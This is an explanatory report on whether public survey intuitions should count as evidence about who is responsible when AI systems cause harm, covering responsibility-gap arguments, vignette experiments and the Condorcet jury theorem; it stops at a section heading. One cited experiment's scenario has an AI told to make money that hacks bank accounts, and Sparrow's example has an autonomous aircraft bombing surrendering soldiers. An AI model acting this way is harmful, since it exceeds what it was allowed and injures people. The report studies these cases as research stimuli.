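# How much weight lay intuitions should carry in judging responsibility for AI

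## The question and the terms it turns on

Over roughly the past decade, psychologists and philosophers have begun asking members of the public whom they hold responsible when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. Philosophers and lawyers were already arguing about who is actually responsible in these cases. People disagree about how much the public's answers should influence that argument, or the rules that hospitals, armies and companies adopt for supervising AI.

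Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage tool to sort arriving patients by urgency. A man comes in with back pain. The tool rates him as low priority, the nurse on the desk accepts the rating, and he dies in the waiting room of a torn artery that a doctor would probably have found on examining him. The nurse could have overruled the tool but saw no reason to. The company that built the tool had told the hospital that the tool makes mistakes, though nobody could have predicted which patients it would rate wrongly.

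Whom people blame for a death is a separate question from who is to blame for it. Anyone can investigate the first by describing the case to a few hundred people and recording what they say. The second is a moral question, and however many people answer, their answers can't settle it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of attitudes in three countries, Kneer and Christen (2024) call these the moral-psychological and the moral-philosophical question, and add a third about law, politics and society.

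Suppose nine in ten respondents blame the nurse. They may not have understood that the tool gave her a rating without reasons, or they may have understood everything and judged her harshly only because the patient died. A large majority can be wrong about whether someone deserves blame, much as it can be wrong about whether a drug works. Morality is supposed to guide what people do and think as well as describe it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* uses this point to explain why some philosophers dismiss survey results.

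Still, it would be odd for philosophers to dismiss such answers out of hand, because they too rely on their reactions to cases. When the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whether a robot could be morally responsible for a killing, part of his argument is that "we typically baulk" at the idea (Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*). If his reaction counts as evidence, anyone who discounts a nurse's or a juror's needs an argument for doing so. Perhaps there is a good one, since philosophers spend longer on these cases and may see complications that other people miss.

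In this report, a lay intuition is a judgement about a case by someone without special training, usually made quickly and without stated reasons. A survey answer is an imperfect record of a lay intuition, since respondents misread stories and take words in senses the researcher did not intend. A considered judgement is one that a person still holds after reflection, with the relevant facts understood and the obvious sources of bias removed. The evidential weight of a judgement is how much our confidence that it is correct should change when we learn that people hold it.

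### Four uses of a survey answer

Suppose most respondents hold the hospital responsible for the man's death. One use of this finding is as evidence that the hospital *is* responsible, just as agreement among witnesses is evidence about an accident. This use requires some reason to think that ordinary people can tell who is responsible and that they did not all make the same mistake.

A more modest use of the finding is as evidence about a word or concept. It then indicates that the word "responsible", as English speakers use it, applies to the hospital. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) explain in *Experimental Philosophy* that philosophers disagree about what judgements about cases can show. Some would draw conclusions only about the ordinary use of a term such as "knowledge", while others hope to learn what knowledge itself is. The difference matters because people can agree on how to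 use a word that applies to nothing, as people in early modern Europe largely did with "witch".

Some philosophers would say that this comparison fails because responsibility, unlike witchcraft, partly consists in what people do. The computer scientist Andreas Matthias, drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, writes that to judge a person responsible is to hold either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is rightly subject to reactions like resentment, gratitude, censure or praise (*The responsibility gap*, 2004). If this is what responsibility is, people's tendency to resent the hospital is part of the practice that determines what responsibility is, and a survey samples that practice directly. But the word "rightly" implies that people can still resent the wrong party, so the practice needs some way to correct such mistakes.

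Finally, the finding may simply be a fact about how people will react, which is useful even if every respondent is mistaken. A hospital that expects patients' families to blame the nurse, whatever an inquiry concludes, has reason to plan for that. So does a legislature that faces a retribution gap, in which people want somebody punished but there is no appropriate target.

The same survey result can be nearly worthless for one of these purposes and excellent for another. A poll of people who badly misunderstand how triage software works is very weak evidence about who deserves blame, but it may predict a jury's reaction rather well. Much confusion about survey evidence arises because people gather it for one purpose and cite it for another.

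### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" itself causes further trouble, because it covers several relations between a person and a harm.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of them. The tool's rating, the nurse's acceptance of it and the hospital's decision to buy the tool all contributed to the man's death. This does not yet make anyone or anything morally responsible, since even a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. Sparrow finds it easy to imagine a robot that is causally responsible for a death, but he doubts that it could be *morally* responsible.

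Unless qualified, "moral responsibility" here means backward-looking accountability, or being an appropriate target of blame or credit for something. Moral responsibility for something bad is blameworthiness. The nurse is blameworthy if she accepted the tool's rating without question while the man was visibly collapsing, but probably not if he looked well and the tool had an excellent record.

Philosophers call a person answerable for something when they owe an explanation for it, which they can do without deserving blame. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system has caused, even after the event, simply by declaring that they take responsibility, just as people give permission by consenting. He rejects a stronger proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, in which a military commander accepts liability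 to blame and punishment in advance. On Kiener's view, the head of the emergency department could tell the family "I answer for this" and would then owe them an account of what happened, without having done anything that merits punishment.

Legal liability can differ from moral responsibility. In many legal systems, an employer must pay compensation for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong. Matthias mostly treats the two together, which suits his purpose, but a survey researcher who did the same could not tell whether respondents morally blamed the hospital or wanted it to pay compensation.

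Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent, monitor, repair or explain, whether or not anyone is to blame. A safety officer the hospital hires a week after the death had no part in causing it and deserves no blame for it, but it is now her job to find out whether the tool misjudges other patients with back pain.

Suppose the nurse had no warning sign and acted as her training required. She is causally responsible, and she is answerable because the family may fairly ask her what she saw, but she is not blameworthy. Her employer would probably pay any damages. On her next shift, she has a duty to check patients like this one more carefully. A respondent asked "How responsible is the nurse?" could honestly choose almost any point on the scale.

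### The responsibility gap

The philosophical argument that most of the surveys address starts from the control principle, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what is sufficiently under their control. Kneer and Christen give the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel and causes damage. She is blameless if she drives carefully, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. The principle is old in ethics, and criminal law also relies on it.

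Matthias applies the principle to machines. He argues that a person has control only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, unless the machine departs from its specification, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns disrupts this arrangement because its behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters in use, and if it uses a neural network, nobody can simply inspect the network to see what it has learned.

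One of Matthias's examples, which is close to the triage case, is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can still do a patient serious emotional and financial harm. The programmer has done the best that anyone could, and so cannot justly be blamed. Matthias says an expert can't check every diagnosis because the designers built the system for places where there is no expert.

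Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers who could be blamed. The programmers may have disclosed that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer ordered the deployment but did not control the choice of target. The machine could be responsible only if it could be punished, which in Sparrow's view requires a capacity to suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do.

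In outline, and close to the reconstruction that Kneer and Christen give, the argument runs:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if it was sufficiently under their control.
2. Some AI systems cause harm that no programmer, owner or user sufficiently controlled.
3. So no human being is morally responsible for that harm.
4. The AI systems are not morally responsible for it either.
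5. So some harm by AI systems is harm for which nobody can justly take the blame.

Such a situation is a responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically do without learning machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap in moral practice and legislation. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

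Most objections are to the second step. According to Himmelreich (2019), the argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and he takes steps towards the more general claim that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. By similar reasoning, the hospital's managers would have some control because they chose to let a fallible tool judge patients, even though they did not choose which patient it would misjudge. The question is whether that is enough control over this particular death. Sparrow considers a similar reply, that an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible when they do. He thinks the comparison fails for weapons that really choose their own targets but allows that it may hold for weapons that are merely unpredictable. A triage tool has no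 ends of its own, so by Sparrow's standard the hospital looks much like the artillery officer. Matthias's version of the argument is more threatening here because it requires only unpredictability, not robust autonomy.

Putting a nurse at the desk does not solve the problem either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision on whether to fire but relies on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer marks an aircraft wrongly, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result, and the nurse is in much the same position.

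Other critics think the argument relies on too rigid a picture of responsibility. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can therefore adjust to new technology. Köhler and colleagues, whom Kneer and Christen also list among the sceptics, argue mainly that everyday thinking about accountability is robust enough to cope with the ways technology involves people in harm. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that responsibility is abundant, with many agents responsible for the same harm.

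Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that either the harm is blameless, like an accident, or designers, manufacturers or regulators deserve some indirect blame, and that there is no gap in either case. The dispute is partly about what "gap" means. They think a gap requires that blame be appropriate but that there be no one to blame. If a gap is instead any harm by an AI system for which nobody justly deserves blame, their blameless accidents are gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) concludes that the current concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones.

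According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots generate responsibility gaps and denies only that the gaps need be a problem. It therefore seems slightly wrong to count him among the deniers too, as people often do. Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no sense. Matthias acknowledges that blameless losses are not new. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the cost, but he worries that such cases are becoming common.

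### How a vignette experiment works

Experimental philosophy uses systematic observation to test factual claims that come up in philosophy. Many of these claims are about what people find intuitive, and philosophers' guesses about that can be badly wrong. Sytsma and colleagues cite the philosopher Hill, who reported that everyone he asked dismissed as absurd the idea of an injured soldier having a severe pain without feeling it. When Reuter and Sytsma gave a similar story to 57 participants, 70.2% said that the soldier had a pain but did not feel it.

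The pain study used one story and counted the answers. A vignette experiment uses two or more versions of a short story that differ only in one feature, and participants rate the parties in it. For the triage case, the AI tool might rate the patient as low priority in one version, and a senior colleague might do so in the other. Participants then rate how morally responsible the nurse is, often on a seven-point scale. Kneer and Christen, whose story was about an autonomous aircraft that commits a war crime, labelled the ends of theirs "not responsible at all" and "completely responsible". They also asked separately about causal responsibility, to encourage participants to distinguish it from moral responsibility.

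In a between-subjects design, each participant reads only one version, which the researchers assign at random. This makes the groups unlikely to differ systematically in age, temperament or anything else that might affect their ratings. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would readily produce, the changed feature is the likely cause. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to countries or personalities, so comparing people on those grounds gives weaker evidence about causes.

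A difference can be statistically reliable and still be tiny, so researchers also report its size. A common measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings scatter within the groups:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average ratings and *s* is the standard deviation pooled across both groups. If the nurse's average rating is 4.8 when she trusted a colleague and 4.0 when she trusted the tool, with a standard deviation of 1.6, then *d* is 0.8 / 1.6, or 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the higher group rate the nurse above the lower group's average.

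Effect size is easy to over-read because it doesn't measure how much blame either group assigns. Averages of 6.8 and 6.0 with the same scatter also give a *d* of 0.5, though both groups would then be holding the nurse firmly responsible. Researchers therefore often also check whether an average lies above or below the midpoint of the scale. Even so, nobody has fixed how much blame a 4 out of 7 represents.

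A between-subjects design is also limited as a test of considered judgement, because no participant compares the two versions. The nurse may get lower ratings when she relied on software, even if every participant would say, on seeing both stories, that the difference should not matter. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees both versions, which Kneer and Christen note tends to reduce bias in judgements of blame. However, participants can then often guess what the researcher is testing, and may adjust their answers to look consistent.

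## What people say about responsibility for harm caused by AI

Kneer and Christen built their experiment on Sparrow's example of the bombed soldiers. In their version, a general sends the aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs the surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, "an experienced human pilot", and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone then rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

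The researchers recruited 398 people through online work platforms. They excluded anyone who failed an attention test, answered too quickly to have read the story, or was not a native speaker of the survey's language. That left 307 people: 103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or an AI flew the aircraft. In all three countries, though, they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one (*d* = 0.62 in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany). The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the whole sample and in the US and Germany separately, but in Japan it did not differ reliably from the midpoint. On the whole, these participants did not resist the idea of a morally responsible machine, although Sparrow expected people to.

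By contrast, participants held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending Woods (*d* = 0.58 in the US, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany). American and German participants rated his responsibility clearly above the midpoint only when the pilot was an AI, while Japanese participants did so in both versions.

Kneer and Christen write in their discussion that people tend to "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system, but their own figures for the general show the opposite. They may have been thinking of a different result, that participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who bombed the soldiers himself. But the pilot chose to bomb the soldiers and the general did not, so we can learn little from this comparison about whether using an AI makes people hold a commander less responsible.

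When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the average did not differ significantly between the human and the AI version in any country. They take this as support for the philosopher John Danaher's prediction that AI would open up retribution gaps, but the support is fairly weak. With about a hundred people per country, half in each version, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the averages are equal. Also, participants rated responsibility but were not asked whether they wanted anyone punished.

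### People who work with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants, in which a team of two makes a morally serious mistake and it is unclear which member is responsible. Participants held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human in the team, although people generally judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as having less autonomy, so they find it a less plausible moral agent and assign more of the responsibility to its human partner.

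An experiment on driving seems at first to contradict this. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant, switched on or off, that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants, all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rated their agreement with statements about responsibility from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's average responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

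Both results can be right, because the comparisons differ. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had help with a driver who had none. Kneer and Christen, like the team studies, compared a human who relied on an AI with a human who relied on another human. Perhaps any helper takes on some of the responsibility, and an AI takes on less of it than a person would. If so, people should blame the triage nurse less than a nurse who sorted the patients unaided, but more than one who followed a senior colleague's advice. (*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) opens with a triage error much like this one.)

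Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more readily when they delegated a task to a machine than when they delegated it to a person. This result is hard to reconcile with the general's higher ratings unless people separate punishment from responsibility.

Research on cars is divided too. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, researchers asked almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, and respondents blamed the human more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on how mock jurors assign fault, contrasts this kind of result with a study by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

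Who did something wrong in the story may help explain the disagreement. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions. In the stories, a human and a machine each act autonomously, and either may break a norm or follow it. Participants put more blame on the one that broke the norm, and the increase was about the same for the human and the machine. In the third study, blame for one party also lowered blame for the other, regardless of which was human.

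In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI system more severely than its user when the user asked it to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts.

A broken norm cannot be the whole explanation, however. Kneer and Christen's pilot commits an obvious war crime in both versions, and participants judged the act about equally wrong in both, yet held the AI much less responsible. The commander may explain the difference. Meier and colleagues' humans and machines act independently of each other, whereas EMEX2 was sent by a commander, so participants who were reluctant to hold a machine fully responsible could assign some of the responsibility to him. None of these studies tested this directly, which would require a version of the war story without the commander.

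### Why anyone would blame a machine

People might blame machines because they attribute to machines the mental states that make a person guilty. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this in *Guilty Artificial Minds* by looking at recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking a risk of serious harm. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season follows and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does. Each of the 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions.

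What Jarvis knew affected participants' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame ratings that remained after setting aside the effects of the other factors (partial eta squared), while the kind of agent accounted for about 4%. Participants judged the action equally wrong for all three agents, but they blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two, mainly in the versions in which people fell ill.

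Participants also blamed the robot that knew about the pollution *less* when people fell ill than when rain prevented this, whereas people usually blame humans more for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can really answer for the harm, and so become less willing to blame the robot. This is an interesting guess, but the result is fragile. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (*p* = 0.078).

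Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. They showed participants four statements together: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. People speaking loosely should prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot. Participants showed no such preference, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute real knowledge to robots.

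This conclusion seems too strong. Participants in the relevant versions had just read "Jarvis knows this", so they were partly recalling the story when they agreed that Jarvis knew. We would also expect this result if people saw no great difference between the four wordings. And on average, participants rejected the claim that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater, whatever kind of agent Jarvis was.

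People attribute much less of a mind to machines when researchers don't stipulate that the machines know things. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, described five real incidents, including one in which a photo service labelled Black people as gorillas, and asked 180 participants to rate the AI's mental capacities, such as planning and feeling emotions. On a seven-point scale, the AI averaged 2.5 for awareness and planning and 1.6 for feeling and personality. But participants who gave the AI higher scores also gave it more of the responsibility.

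In the largest recent survey of this kind, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 14 real AI products and 12 other things, ranging from a plate to an adult human. The survey measured moral agency, the capacity to do right and wrong, by averaging two ratings on a scale of 0 to 100: how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The adult human scored 94.3. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored 54.6, about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 23.2.

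Ladak and colleagues' survey is broadly consistent with the older experiments, in which people placed AI systems somewhere between objects and persons. But it suggests that "AI" is too coarse a category, since the car scored more than twice as high as the vacuum cleaner. Every AI system also scored far below a corporation, whereas Stuart and Kneer's robot came close to one. Their robot made its own decisions and, in half of the versions, knew what it was doing. Participants in 2021 had to imagine both that robot and EMEX2. Ratings of these imagined machines may not carry over to the products people use now, or to what people think of those products after years of use.

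### What the question asks for

Most studies so far have used only one meaning of "responsible". In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked about eight. They used records of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In one study, 200 participants read about a human judge who followed the advice of either an AI program or another judge. In the other, 194 participants read about bail decisions made by an AI program or a human judge acting alone. Each participant read eight cases, four involving an AI and four involving only humans.

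Participants then rated how far they agreed that the adviser or decision-maker had the task of protecting the defendant's rights (or, for other participants, preventing further crimes), had the authority to do it, had the skills for it and should see that it was done. They gave humans higher ratings than AI programs on all four. But they rated humans and AI programs about the same on whether they had caused the outcome, deserved blame for it and should compensate those harmed. In this study, whether people held humans more responsible than AI therefore depended on which kind of responsibility they were asked about.

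Participants rated blame and liability lowest of all the notions, for judges as well as for programs, so the similar blame ratings don't show an eagerness to blame software. They most wanted a justification of the decision from both, which means they wanted answerability more than blame. They also saw both kinds of adviser or decision-maker, so the blame ratings were similar even when participants could compare the two directly.

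*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

### What the answer sheet allows

Joo's experiments show how much results can depend on the form of the answer. Joo tested whether describing an AI as human-like would shift blame onto it and away from the people behind it. In one experiment, the AI was described as either an ordinary program or a "tall 30-year-old male" who likes hiking and has a dog, and 163 participants rated each party's fault separately on a seven-point scale. In a later experiment, 101 participants considered a case in which a company's video-screening AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and they had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties.

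| Party | Separate ratings (1–7), human-like AI | Separate ratings (1–7), plain AI | Share of 100%, human-like AI | Share of 100%, plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 3.03 | 2.36 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 30.1 | 31.0 |
| Programmer | 6.13 | 5.78 | 25.4 | 22.5 |
| Company | 6.04 | 5.63 | 23.2 | 29.5 |
| Government | 5.23 | 5.02 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

In both experiments, participants blamed the human-like AI more than the plain one. The company's share of the blame fell only when the shares had to add up to 100%. When participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, the company's rating went up slightly, though not reliably.

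This is partly because the total is fixed, so if the AI's share rises, someone else's must fall, even if the participant thinks no better of anyone than before. But the share that falls need not be the company's. In Joo's survey of the five real incidents, where participants also divided 100%, those who saw more of a mind in the AI likewise gave the company less.

Still, the evidence for a shift away from the company is thin. The differences in the later experiment are significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction and halves the *p*-value. On a two-tailed test, the company's *p*-value would be about 0.09. Joo also had not predicted which party would benefit. The two experiments used different stories as well as different scales, so the response format is the likely cause of the discrepancy but not the only possible one. Joo mentions that an earlier study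 by other researchers found a similar discrepancy between the two formats.

The results also depend on which parties participants are asked to judge. Kneer and Christen asked about a pilot and a general, and the AI pilot's average was above the midpoint. Joo also asked about the programmer, the company and the government, and the AI received at most about 3 out of 7, or between 6% and 10% of the total. Participants can't blame a programmer or manufacturer if they aren't asked about one. The harms and the machines also differed, though, so the list of parties can't explain the whole difference.

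Averages can also hide differences between participants. In Joo's later experiment, the plain AI's average share was 5.8%, with a standard deviation twice as large, at 11.8. Since nobody could give the AI less than zero, most participants must have given it very little and a few must have given it a lot. Stuart and Kneer cite earlier experiments by Malle and colleagues in which 60–70% of participants were comfortable with blaming an artificial agent, which leaves a substantial minority who were not. A middling average may therefore conceal disagreement about whether blaming a machine makes sense at all.

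In their driving study, Longin and colleagues found that people give an AI assistant a share of the responsibility even though they describe it as a tool, but this finding also needs careful interpretation. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the switched-off assistant scored 143 points below the driver. The driver's score could not exceed 100, so the assistant's average was at most −43. Switching it on added 47 points, bringing its average to at most about 4. Participants therefore firmly rejected the idea that the assistant was responsible when it was off, and were roughly undecided when it was on. They gave it much more responsibility when the driver avoided the crash, about as much as they gave the driver.

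A follow-up with 194 new participants replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device. Participants rated the device no more responsible for a crash when it had been on than when it had been off, which suggests that the word "AI" partly explains why people hold an AI responsible. But they still rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device had been on. Longin and colleagues do not count this as an effect, because it was not significant in their main analysis, but the confidence interval they give for it excludes zero. People may hold a driver somewhat less responsible when any warning system is on, with or without AI.

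### What recurs, and who was asked

Despite these differences, two findings recur. Participants usually assign an AI system at least a little responsibility, and seldom treat it as they would a storm or a broken wheel. They also still hold humans responsible. In Kneer and Christen's study, they held the general more responsible because of the AI. In Joo's, they put most of the responsibility on the programmer, the company and the other humans, even when the AI had a name and a hobby. The studies from 2025 and 2026 support both findings.

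The size of the AI's share is much less settled. It depends on the machine, on which other parties appear in the question, and on whether participants are dividing a fixed total. It is also uncertain how the outcome affects judgments. Participants in Stuart and Kneer's study blamed a robot less when harm occurred, and those in Longin and colleagues' study gave an AI assistant more credit than blame. But participants in Lima and colleagues' study praised human decision-makers considerably more than AI ones, so people do not generally give machines extra credit.

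Nearly all of these people were volunteers on websites that pay small sums for short tasks. Lima and colleagues compared their participants with the US population. About two thirds of them were under 35, and fewer than 3% were 65 or over, compared with 14.9% of the population. Roughly half had a university degree, compared with 30% nationally. Nearly six in ten called themselves liberal, compared with a third of Americans. Black Americans are 13% of the population but made up 4.5% of one sample and 7.2% of the other, which is a weakness in a study about bail.

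Ladak and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, which made it more representative. But as Joo points out, people who do surveys online are probably more at ease with technology than those who don't, and the matching doesn't correct for that. Longin and colleagues found that gender and education made no difference to their results, but they could only compare online workers with one another.

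The studies also cover a narrow range of countries. Kneer and Christen found much the same pattern in all three countries they studied, and they cite an earlier comparison of the US and Japan by Komatsu and colleagues with a similar result. But they note that their three populations are all educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and that moral judgements sometimes differ more widely across the rest of the world.

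The participants also had no personal connection to the events, unlike the nurse at the desk or the dead man's family. They read a few sentences about a death or a denied bail application and answered using sliders. They didn't have to discuss the case with anyone who disagreed, as jurors do.

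## The case that lay agreement is evidence about who is responsible

Courts in many countries let people without legal training decide whether a defendant is guilty. Jurors hear far more about a case than survey respondents do, but both groups have had the same practice at judging blame. Nearly every adult assigns blame at work and at home, listens to excuses, sometimes learns whether they were true, and occasionally takes the blame. A ward manager who hears that a nurse missed a symptom knows to ask whether she could have seen it, even if he has never heard of the control principle.

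Philosophers rely on this practice too, most openly when they argue about free will. Compatibilists think that people could be morally responsible even if determinism were true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists disagree. *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) collects passages in which each side claims that common sense supports it. Robert Kane wrote that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" and that philosophers have to talk them out of it. William Lycan called compatibilism "the default position".

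Nahmias and colleagues surveyed ordinary people because nobody had done so systematically. In their story, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature and the state of the universe that a man called Jeremy will rob a certain bank at a certain time. It makes this prediction 20 years before he is born, and he robs the bank as predicted. Of the students who answered a question about blame, 83% judged him morally blameworthy.

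Nahmias and colleagues conclude from such results that the view most people share has "squatters' rights", meaning that its opponents must argue against it. But this only settles who has to argue first, not how much more probable a view becomes when we learn that most people hold it. In the handbook chapter *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility*, Björnsson asks whether agreement could be evidence in that stronger sense, and finds the case for it better than many philosophers would expect.

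### How weak judgements add up

The argument, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose each judge of a yes-or-no question has the same probability *p* of answering correctly, whichever answer is true. The judges are also independent, meaning that if we knew the true answer, learning how some of them replied would not help us predict how the others will.

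Now suppose that *h* judges say yes and *k* say no. If the true answer is yes, then *h* judges were right and *k* were wrong, and the probability of those replies is *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ᵏ. If the true answer is no, the same replies have probability (1 − *p*)ʰ*p*ᵏ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*h* − *k*)

If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, this equals the odds that yes is correct. Odds of *O* to 1 correspond to a probability of *O* / (1 + *O*).

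Björnsson's first example has 100 judges who are each right with probability .55, of whom 61 agree. The lead is 61 − 39 = 22, and .55/.45 is about 1.222. Raising 1.222 to the power of 22 gives odds of about 83 to 1, or a probability of .988. In his second example, the judges are barely better than a coin, at .505, but there are 1,000 of them and 605 agree. The lead is 210, the odds are about 67 to 1, and the probability is .985. (Björnsson gives both as over .99, which is slightly more than the formula yields.)

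The formula includes the size of the lead, but not the number of judges or the percentage who agree. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, points out how odd this is. A jury of 12 that votes unanimously has a lead of 12, while a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 has a lead of 14. If the jurors are equally reliable, the large jury's bare majority is more likely to be right than the small jury's unanimous vote.

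Agreement in a large group can be evidence even when each person is a weak judge, because most of what sways a weak judge, such as mood or a careless reading, has nothing to do with the truth. These influences, which Björnsson calls noise, sway different people in different directions and roughly cancel out in a large group, whereas the truth rarely makes a difference but always sways people in the same direction. Agreement can also be a sign that the people who agree are competent. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier showed in simulations that when people make independent and unbiased estimates, those whose answers converge tend to be more accurate. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, they found that people draw this inference about informants.

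So a philosopher can't dismiss lay opinion merely by saying that ordinary people are bad at philosophy, because the opinions of enough people may be good evidence even if each of them is very bad at it.

### When the minority is probably right

The formula assumes that judges are equally reliable whichever answer is true. Björnsson shows what can happen if they are not.

Suppose we can explain why many people would reject compatibilism even if it were true, but not why many would reject incompatibilism if *it* were true. We might then expect 75% of people to give an incompatibilist answer if incompatibilism is true, and 50% if compatibilism is true. Suppose also that incompatibilism starts with a probability of .75, or odds of 3 to 1. We ask 100 people, and a majority of 58 give the incompatibilist answer.

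To find the new odds for incompatibilism, we multiply the old odds by the probability of this result if incompatibilism is true, divided by its probability if compatibilism is true:

3 × (.75⁵⁸ × .25⁴²) / (.50⁵⁸ × .50⁴²) = 3 × 1.5⁵⁸ × 0.5⁴² ≈ 0.011

These odds are about 90 to 1 against incompatibilism, so compatibilism has a probability of about .99, even though only 42 people supported it. We would expect about 75 incompatibilist answers if incompatibilism were true and about 50 if compatibilism were true, and the actual number, 58, is much closer to 50. On these assumptions, incompatibilism would need at least 63 supporters to be the more probable view.

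The same could happen with the triage nurse. Björnsson mentions Mandelbaum and Ripley's suggestion that people tend to assume someone must be responsible whenever something bad happens. If so, many respondents would blame the nurse even if she were blameless. Suppose 70 in 100 would blame her if she were blameless, and 90 in 100 would if she deserved blame. A survey in which 75 in 100 blame her would then be evidence that she is blameless.

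Those percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Björnsson points out that we would need to know what responsibility is if a given answer is correct, and how people's judgements might track or miss it. This is much of what philosophers were already arguing about. But anyone who takes a majority at face value also assumes that error rates are the same on both sides.

### Whether AI surveys meet the conditions

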